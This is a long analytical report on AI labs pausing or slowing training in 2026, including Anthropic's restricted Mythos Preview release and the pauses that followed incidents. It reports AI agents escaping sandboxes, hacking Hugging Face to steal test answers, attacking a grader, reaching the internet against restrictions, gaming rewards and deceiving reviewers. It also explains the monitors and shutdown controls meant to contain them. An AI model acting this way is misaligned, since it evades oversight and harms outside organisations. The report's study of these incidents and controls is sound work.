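Opponents doubt that even a year would be decisive, partly because hard problems need insights in a certain order. Suppose a solution takes ten discoveries, each of which leads to the next and takes three weeks of experiments. All ten take 30 weeks whether the company has one team or a hundred, and a five-month pause is long enough for about seven. Extra agents can search more widely at each step but can't begin the eighth step before finishing the seventh.

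Chen and colleagues raise a practical version of this worry. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took half an hour. Harder faults may appear only when an AI has been working on its own for days, and researchers may need many long runs to observe them. A five-month pause has time for about 7,200 half-hour experiments run one after another, but only 50 three-day ones. A company with enough computers can run many long experiments at once, but it still has to wait for each batch to finish before learning from the results. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to keep improving under these conditions, but perhaps more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

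The experiments so far don't show how much of alignment work has to be done in sequence. The blackmail work was partly sequential, because the researchers had to diagnose the fault before they could design good training data, but it involved few steps. Fixing scheming may take more, and nobody knows how many.

Other doubters think that the decisive problems appear only in stronger systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for his colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. If he is right, months spent on today's models may yield excellent results on problems that were never going to cause a catastrophe. Kutasov and colleagues partly agree, writing that the alignment of superintelligent AI is still unsolved and that models could not yet do catastrophic damage through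 faults like a readiness to blackmail.

The decline in monitoring illustrates these doubters' concern, since monitors have become less effective as models have become more capable. A company that had spent 2025 perfecting monitors that read a model's reasoning would have found them less useful by the end of 2026. The same history supports Greenblatt and Larsen's advice to wait until the strongest models exist and pause then. Researchers can study hidden reasoning now because models have begun to do it. The doubt is stronger for an early pause than a late one, although researchers still can't use a late pause to find faults that emerge only in the next generation of models.

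People who want to shut down the development of superintelligence altogether take this objection furthest, arguing that an AI able to do the difficult part of alignment research will already be too dangerous to trust with it. Supporters of a controlled slowdown think that people can get useful research out of AIs somewhat beyond human ability, at least in some fields, while keeping them under control. The agents of 2026 provide some support for both views. They did useful research under supervision, and most of their cheating was petty and visible, but a few tried to deceive their reviewers in experiments where they had very little to gain.

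A company that delays reaching a critical level of capability by a year gives up twelve months of lead. Greenblatt's range for Plan C ends at nine months, so under that plan a leader that accepted Amodei's estimate would have to hope that the first nine months of a pause are worth much more than the months after them. No experiment has yet measured how the chance of success grows with the length of a pause.

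## Claude Mythos Preview and its restricted release

A company can also use months of its lead to help people outside it. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into software that the company would not release it to the public. Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar, and kept training stronger models in the meantime. Anthropic had also withheld the first Claude in 2022, but this time both the company and its critics tracked what the delay achieved.

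### What the model could do

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method for doing so. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

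Anthropic's best public model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Mythos Preview found far more and could also write exploits for them. It reproduced a vulnerability and wrote a working exploit on the first attempt in 83.1% of cases.

UK AISI independently tested an early version and described the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The hardest exercise that any model had come close to finishing was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, and the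 test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once given access to them.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about 15 such tests and estimated that the version Anthropic's partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a range of three to 13 months. Epoch AI found a clear leap in the ability to write exploits but was less sure of one in the ability to find flaws. Anthropic had paid for a great deal of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. One startup reported that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased.

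### Who got the model, and on what terms

Anthropic said it held the model back because it did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous uses. It planned to try new safeguards on a less capable Opus model first. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. Anthropic therefore did not cancel a launch, though it did give up potential sales.

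Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Its partners included the three big cloud providers, Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom; the networking and security companies Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; Apple; the bank JPMorgan Chase; and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to search their own systems and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised a public report within 90 days. The first update came after 45 days.

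Anthropic widened access in stages. On 2 June, it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was admitting about 150 more organisations. They included power, water and telecoms companies and healthcare providers, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. By October, security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models.

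### Flaws found, reported and fixed

Outsiders can see only part of the work, because companies that find flaws in their own products usually fix them without saying which tool they used. Anthropic publishes running totals on a dashboard for open-source software, which anyone may inspect and volunteers often maintain. The May figures below come from Coopersmith's record of that dashboard, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), and from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026) and include flaws found by other Claude models.

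| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The security company VulnCheck drew a much harsher conclusion. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), its researcher Patrick Garrity counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and only 15 of those had been added since early September. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Anthropic had told maintainers about another 4,866 flaws that the ledger did not show as fixed.

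Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why Anthropic's total is nearly three times as high. The 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a repair, whether or not they answered the report, while the 217 includes only entries with the status "fixed". Anthropic's total was 421 when Garrity looked in September, so maintainers had patched about 208 more flaws by November, rather than the 15 implied by the smaller count. Even on Anthropic's count, seven of every eight reported flaws had no known repair after seven months.

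Neither total covers the partners' own products, where the results were better. By 22 May, partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than the ledger's total count of fixed flaws in November. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations published 262% more serious vulnerabilities in May than their 2025 average. More spending on searches, including by OpenAI, may account for some of the rise.

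VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the company had exaggerated the danger. The figure can't show whether it had, because the purpose of finding the flaws early was to fix them before anyone attacked. It does suggest that the published flaws gave criminals little immediate help.

### Why repair was slower than discovery

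A model can search code continuously, but people have to confirm that each flaw is real, judge its severity, report it to the maintainer, and design and release a fix. Anthropic hired six outside firms to check the findings. In October, it wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had reviewed about 6,000 candidate flaws in six months and remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity". At 1,000 a month, checking the roughly 28,000 candidates that Anthropic had neither reviewed nor reported by November would take more than two years, even if its models found nothing new.

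Many confirmed flaws also remained unreported. The outside firms had judged 6,009 findings valid by November, but Anthropic had sent only 1,862 of these to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates, and Anthropic says it had not reported many others because it lacked the staff. It sent another 3,225 reports without the firms' review, often because the maintainers had asked for everything at once.

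The maintainers then had their own backlog. In May, several told Anthropic that they were badly short of time, and some asked it to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, which is quick for one flaw but too slow for a volunteer who receives dozens.

Many reports also turned out to matter less than the model had estimated. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical in severity and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic says that 94.2% of the findings its outside firms reviewed were genuine, but this rate includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers will probably never repair. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 examined by early November,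 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Curl is a harder test than most projects because its code is among the most heavily checked in the world.

Delay also wasted work. Between September and November, ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from two to about 1,650. Garrity had warned that the longer Anthropic held findings, the more often somebody else would report them first.

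AI did not remove the shortage of people who can write patches. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to patch six complex, high-impact vulnerabilities. The patches seldom closed every route of attack without changing how the software behaved, and they often passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place.

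Companies patching their own code did far better than open-source projects, even with a weaker model. In three weeks, business customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to companies being able to fix their own code without first persuading a volunteer. This suggests that more reviewers and paid maintainers would have helped open-source projects more than a stronger model did. Anthropic could have arranged some of that help before it finished Mythos Preview.

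### How long the head start lasted

On 7 April, Graham told Axios that other companies would release models with similar abilities in six to 18 months. AISI published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 April. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview, and did better on a range of shorter hacking tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public with strict safeguards and gave vetted defenders a version with fewer. On that comparison, a similar model was generally available about three weeks after Anthropic announced that its own was too dangerous to release.

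The comparison made OpenAI look better than it should have, however, because AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI explains that Glasswing partners received a much stronger version. AISI reported on that version in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which also covered a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", that no model had completed before.

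| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, partners' version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure small differences. If two equally good models succeeded in nine of their 20 combined attempts, a given one of them would lead by six to three or more nearly one time in five. Epoch AI's wider set of tests still put the partners' version well ahead, at seven months above the trend compared with about three for GPT-5.5. The difference is roughly four months of ordinary progress, though the ranges overlap. In June, Epoch AI noted that no other model had completed "Cooling Tower", so by this measure the lead had lasted at least nine weeks.

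Defenders most need to know when attackers will be able to use such a model without safeguards. Open-weight models come closest to this because anyone can download them and remove the developer's protections. In July, AISI reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best of them, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the shorter delay also applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have arrived between August and November. AISI warned against assuming so, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had been unusually large advances.

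British and American government testers found that the next strong open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, was still far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. However, K3's safeguards did nothing to stop the testers. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights at the end of July, so defenders probably kept some advantage over users of open models for at least four months.

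Software companies customarily get 90 days to repair a flaw before its finder publishes the details. Four months is longer than that, but 23 days is much shorter, so whether defenders had enough time depended on how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, which Anthropic could not control.

### Unequal access and commercial benefit

The organisations that gained most were already among the richest. SecurityPal (2026), a security vendor, argued that large companies got faster repairs while volunteers got a backlog. Anthropic responded by giving the 150 organisations access in June and launching a $35 million fund for open-source security in August (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). In October it began offering maintainers free scans on request. These measures address part of the complaint, but the scans leave some of the checking to the maintainers,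 who have the least time for it.

White House officials also pressed Anthropic, on national security grounds, not to give the model to a wider group, according to a Wall Street Journal report from late April. Each new partner is another place from which access can leak. SingerLewak's *Anthropic's Mythos Preview* (2026) mentions a report that somebody had gained unauthorised access through an outside vendor, and notes that by 29 April Anthropic had neither named the vendor nor explained how it happened. A company that can't test every applicant's defences therefore has some reason to begin with large firms, even though this makes access less equal.

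One objection is that the warning was also an advertisement. Garrity wondered whether Glasswing was an "overhyped marketing campaign", because Anthropic had offered little evidence for its claims at the launch. The free credits let future customers try the model, and three of the partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to it through their cloud services. Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck has a commercial interest too, because it sells vulnerability data and ended its critical review by promoting its products.

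Anthropic answers the charge of thin evidence by saying that publishing details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. It instead publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each flaw, so that outsiders can later check that it didn't invent the finding. Tests by AISI and Epoch AI support its main claim about the model's ability to write exploits, but they don't show that a general release with safeguards would have been disastrous. Anthropic wrote in May that no company had strong enough safeguards for models of this kind. OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5, which came close to Mythos Preview, and no catastrophe had followed.

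### Withholding a model while training the next

Anthropic gave defenders this time without slowing its research. On 9 June, about two months after announcing Mythos Preview, it released Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records two further versions. Anthropic lost revenue, and perhaps some influence over how the public first encountered such models, but the restriction did not shrink its lead in capability because the company kept training at full speed.

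In October, Amodei listed going four months without a general release of the Mythos models among Anthropic's costly decisions. He presumably meant the time until Anthropic offered the public something comparable, since the company was still limiting Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations that autumn. The delay cost Anthropic sales, which a company can recover, and gave its alignment researchers no extra time before the next model existed.

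The restriction limited misuse by outsiders, but it did not prevent the July incident in AISI's test, because AISI was one of the few organisations with access to Mythos 5. A wider release might have led to more such incidents.

Stopping training in April would not have kept other developers from reaching the same level, unless they depended on copying Anthropic, but it would have given Anthropic's staff time to study Mythos Preview before they built Mythos 5. Patching the world's software did not require a pause, and the reviewers and maintainers who slowed the work were mostly not the people training the next model.

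## The training pauses of August to October 2026

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview but kept building stronger models. That summer, after AI models attacked real organisations, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their training.

In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to the authorities days before OpenAI traced it to its own models (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

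### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that society might need more time, but that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

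They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later.

The signers included Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an early count of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or about 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of each company's staff on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz noticed that Elon Musk's xAI was missing. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, which was easy to do because it required nothing of them.

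By the end of July, Altman had said that the attack forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, Axios reported. The company was thus already doing part of what the signers thought competition prevented. But in early September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios.

### OpenAI's two weeks without reinforcement learning

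OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but described it in the past tense. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) dates the pause to late July.

The company gave two reasons, the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's scaling policy. Astra had taken no part in the attack.

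Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided job by job what could restart. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It deactivated and encrypted a research prototype, the stronger of the two models behind the attack. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, along with many jobs involving Astra. Smaller training runs and tests continued, and OpenAI did not mention stopping pre-training.

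Before restarting, OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly, so that a single breach would not give a model access to the internet. It also expanded its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the job.

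OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. This overhead may end up delaying research more than the pause. If all of OpenAI's work were monitored, 12 months of computing would support only ten months of research (12 / 1.2). If only a quarter were monitored, the loss would still be about 17 days a year.

METR and Redwood Research examined the attack. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Redwood concluded the agents were chasing a high score rather than following a longer-term scheme. The only public evidence of the pause was OpenAI's own account, and OpenAI gave no figures for how much training it had stopped.

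On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra met the Critical level, the first OpenAI model to do so. OpenAI released Astra within days, with stronger safeguards, after UK AISI had tested it. Nolan reports that OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that level until it could build better controls. OpenAI can reasonably say it built them in the 25 days after 7 August, when it first said it could not rule out Critical ability. But it was rewriting the framework at the time, so outsiders had no settled version to judge the decision by.

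### What Anthropic stopped

After break-ins by Claude models, which Anthropic and AISI reported on 30 July and 4 August, Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks it also stopped training unreleased models in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks that score the model automatically. Other reinforcement learning continued, and employees were still making heavy use of Mythos 5 and a stronger internal system, Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

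In the meantime, Anthropic built a classifier that recognises attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic changed the version used in training so that models would not learn to evade the classifier. Under its new rules, outside testers should run hacking tests without internet access by default and check that every task can be solved, because a model facing an impossible task tends to look for a way around it. By 31 August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better classifier.

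Anthropic announced the pause only on that date. On 14 August it had said that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its new risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. The pause was probably under way by then. The two statements are compatible, since Anthropic had stopped certain kinds of training and not a whole model. But for two weeks OpenAI seemed to be the only company that had stopped anything, and Anthropic's pause couldn't encourage rivals to hold back while it was hidden.

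Anthropic had also slowed some of its research earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model had begun to game its rewards. By spring, the company was producing practice tasks faster than it could check them, and it found that some runs had accidentally trained on a model's chain of thought, which could teach models to hide their reasoning. So in April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, and found faults in more than 10% of the environments. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers temporarily left pre-training and reinforcement learning. Anthropic was therefore training at slightly below full speed while it withheld Mythos Preview, but METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled, which suggests that the loss was small.

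In an experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's released models did nothing as bad in the same hacking simulations. The company suspects that flawed tasks its checks had missed contributed to the July incidents. If so, repairing those tasks served alignment as well as quality control.

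Anthropic agreed to an outside investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, and allowed employees to share confidential information with METR. The investigation covers the incidents reported on 30 July, so it can explain why the models misbehaved but won't necessarily show how much training Anthropic stopped.

### OpenAI's eleven days in September

On 20 September, 33 days after OpenAI announced its new safeguards, one of its research models found a way to send questions to a public chatbot during an information-search task, although it was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

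OpenAI halted training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for recursive self-improvement, wrote that "all inference" for those models had stopped, meaning they weren't running at all. The halt did not cover weaker models. It was broader than the summer pause but lasted only until 1 October.

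Before restarting, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and attack its own system again to look for others. On 28 September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star". It was still working on a framework, so the documentation was probably not a firm condition for the restart three days later.

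OpenAI may not have found every incident. The research firm Transluce said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions about it.

### The rules OpenAI adopted in November

On 18 November, OpenAI published new measures covering research, use by its own staff and release to customers in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier models now train without a live internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, and a central system can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI's strongest models also test the containment continually. A model has to pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

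These rules directly address September's failure. But the 35-second limit starts when somebody gives the order, so it does not help with a breach nobody has noticed.

Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would work inside the company. The company's rules for them cover interviews with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Assessors with this access might have found the faulty shutdown before a model did. But their job is to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring, which is a different task from confirming that a training run has stopped.

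### Repairing a fault or spending a lead

All three pauses were mainly for repairs. Each began after models had got out of control, and the companies restarted work as they fixed what had gone wrong. Even a developer with no lead would have had to pause, because it can't keep running agents that break into other people's computers. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon welcomed the pauses but added, "Next time let's do it proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events."

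Plan C, by contrast, calls for a stop that is planned in advance and lasts for months. OpenAI's two halts lasted 25 days in total. Even if they had stopped all progress, that total would be less than half of the two months at the low end of Greenblatt's range.

OpenAI's decision to put its largest run on hold came closer to burning a lead, because the company was postponing a gain in capability until safety work had caught up. It wanted "more evidence of alignment before proceeding" and used smaller runs to get it. It did not disclose what evidence would be enough or how long it was willing to wait.

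Anthropic's April freeze also went beyond repairing the damage from an incident, since it came three months before the company reported any break-ins. But it stopped changes to the training tasks, not training itself.

### Which company was ahead

A company can use up a lead by pausing only if it is ahead, and no public measure shows conclusively who was ahead that summer. American officials had suspended Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its public model Fable 5 for several weeks, then made OpenAI release GPT-5.6 in restricted tiers because they judged its abilities similar. Mythos 5 came out on 9 June and GPT-5.6 was still new in late July, so Anthropic was probably some weeks ahead on released models.

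The unreleased models are harder to compare. Anthropic's Model 2 was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", but a much smaller step than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, as Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes. OpenAI released Astra in early September amid talk of a "generational leap", and within a week revealed that an even stronger model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. By then OpenAI was probably at least level with Anthropic.

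OpenAI, which announced the larger pause, seems to have gained ground around that time. The pause can't have caused this. OpenAI had presumably done most of Astra's training already, and delaying its largest run would set back only later models. Anthropic also stopped part of its training in the same weeks, which reduced any ground either company lost to the other.

Nolan wrote on 2 September that Anthropic was the second leading developer to disclose a pause, so Google DeepMind and Meta had apparently announced none, although their employees had also signed the letter. In September Anthropic had a new model, Mythos 5.1, which it reportedly withheld from UK AISI before release (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). AISI had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic visibly lost its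 position by pausing, but these pauses were too short and partial to show much about how far a developer would fall behind in a longer, fuller one.

### Whether the companies took enough time

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought the August pause was a good sign and a possible guide for the future. In her view, pacing means giving companies "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether they choose to take it or someone makes them, rather than setting a fixed delay.

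By that standard the summer pause was too short, since the safeguards it produced failed in September. A fixed two-month delay might not have worked better, because the company could have spent it on the wrong weakness. Toner's standard is also difficult in practice because the companies set their own bars and decide when they have met them. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally.

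Freedman also thought that without a pause, more of OpenAI's researchers would have left. Several senior people already had, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, who had led work on mission alignment and signed the July letter. Axios does not report why they left, so their departures are weak evidence of what the staff thought about the pause.

Steven Adler, who once worked at OpenAI, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". He was already committed to a coordinated solution, as his nonprofit, Guidelight AI Standards, had supported the July letter, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. He also thought that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing, and the failed shutdown three weeks later supported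 this view.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in early September, accused both companies of racing to self-improving superintelligence and wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him about the danger, putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Pachocki, whose company had just released Astra, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. If they are right, a company can still work out how long it needs to repair a sandbox, but nobody can yet say how long it would need to align superintelligence.

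## Anthropic's training delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model from November until at least January. No other company has come closer to burning its lead in practice. The pauses that summer and autumn had followed break-ins and escapes, but he wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted this delay. Anthropic also had some kind of lead to give up, since the testing company Artificial Analysis had ranked its Claude Fable 5.2 first among public models thirteen days earlier.

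### The plan Amodei published in September

The announcement came in the second of two essays. In the first, on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that in six to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would put the start of the danger between March and September 2027, and a model that starts pre-training in January could well be finished by then.

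He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both finished models and the way the company trains them.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
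- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, regardless of what others did. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He said companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders should confirm that they have.

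According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft welcomed the plan within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, disagreed, and Washington called the plan a hoax.

### Five principles for a law

In the November essay, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for federal legislation on frontier developers. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a long Chinese report on the essay and the response to it, gives the contents of the five principles:

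- **Risk assessment.** A company assesses alignment, monitoring and security every time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties test models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. The government can stop the release, training or use of a model whose risk is unacceptable.
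- **Embedded evaluators.** The law requires every frontier developer to admit them.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company has to wait before it uses a much more capable model to improve later ones.
- **Pacing the frontier.** Nobody may train or deploy a model beyond a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

Johnson reports that Amodei considered two ways of enforcing the last principle. A government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or it could block models that lack safeguards. Amodei prefers blocking models, because a company can then resume progress by making its technology safer. He suggested that Congress could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted.

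He wants a law because one careless company can endanger the public even if all the others are careful. He writes that it should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can go further, and that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes.

Amodei still regards halting AI development as neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and the world would lose its benefits. He wants to go slowly enough to steer during "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". He argues that America is far enough ahead of China to take precautions, provided it tightens export controls on chips, restricts Chinese access to foreign data centres and stops rivals from copying American models. This amounts to burning the lead on a national scale, with a law requiring every American company to take part.

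### What Anthropic held back

Early reports differed on what Anthropic had done. Johnson opened by describing a pause in the release of the latest model and a limit on employees' use of it. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also opened with a pause in releases. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, wrote that the delay affected an unreleased generation and that the current models remained on sale.

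The reports describe separate decisions. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists the training delay, the release pause and a new waiting period separately, and Johnson quotes Amodei also describing a restriction on internal use.

| Decision | What it holds back | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training delay | Work on the next generation | January at the earliest |
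| Pause in general release | Customers' access to new frontier models | When Anthropic's misuse classifiers are good enough |
| Limited internal deployment | Full use of one frontier model by staff | After more testing and stronger monitoring |
| 14-day wait (a trial) | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training |

Anthropic found that its existing misuse classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, fell short of the standard that more capable models require. Amodei wrote that the company had "recently paused" general release, which had delayed some launches. He didn't name a model. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, so the pause either delayed launches before that or applies to models the public hasn't seen. Either way, Anthropic loses sales, but the pause doesn't reduce its lead in capability. Amodei also described the limits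 on internal use in the past tense, so they may already have ended.

Only the training delay and the 14-day wait slow the next generation directly.

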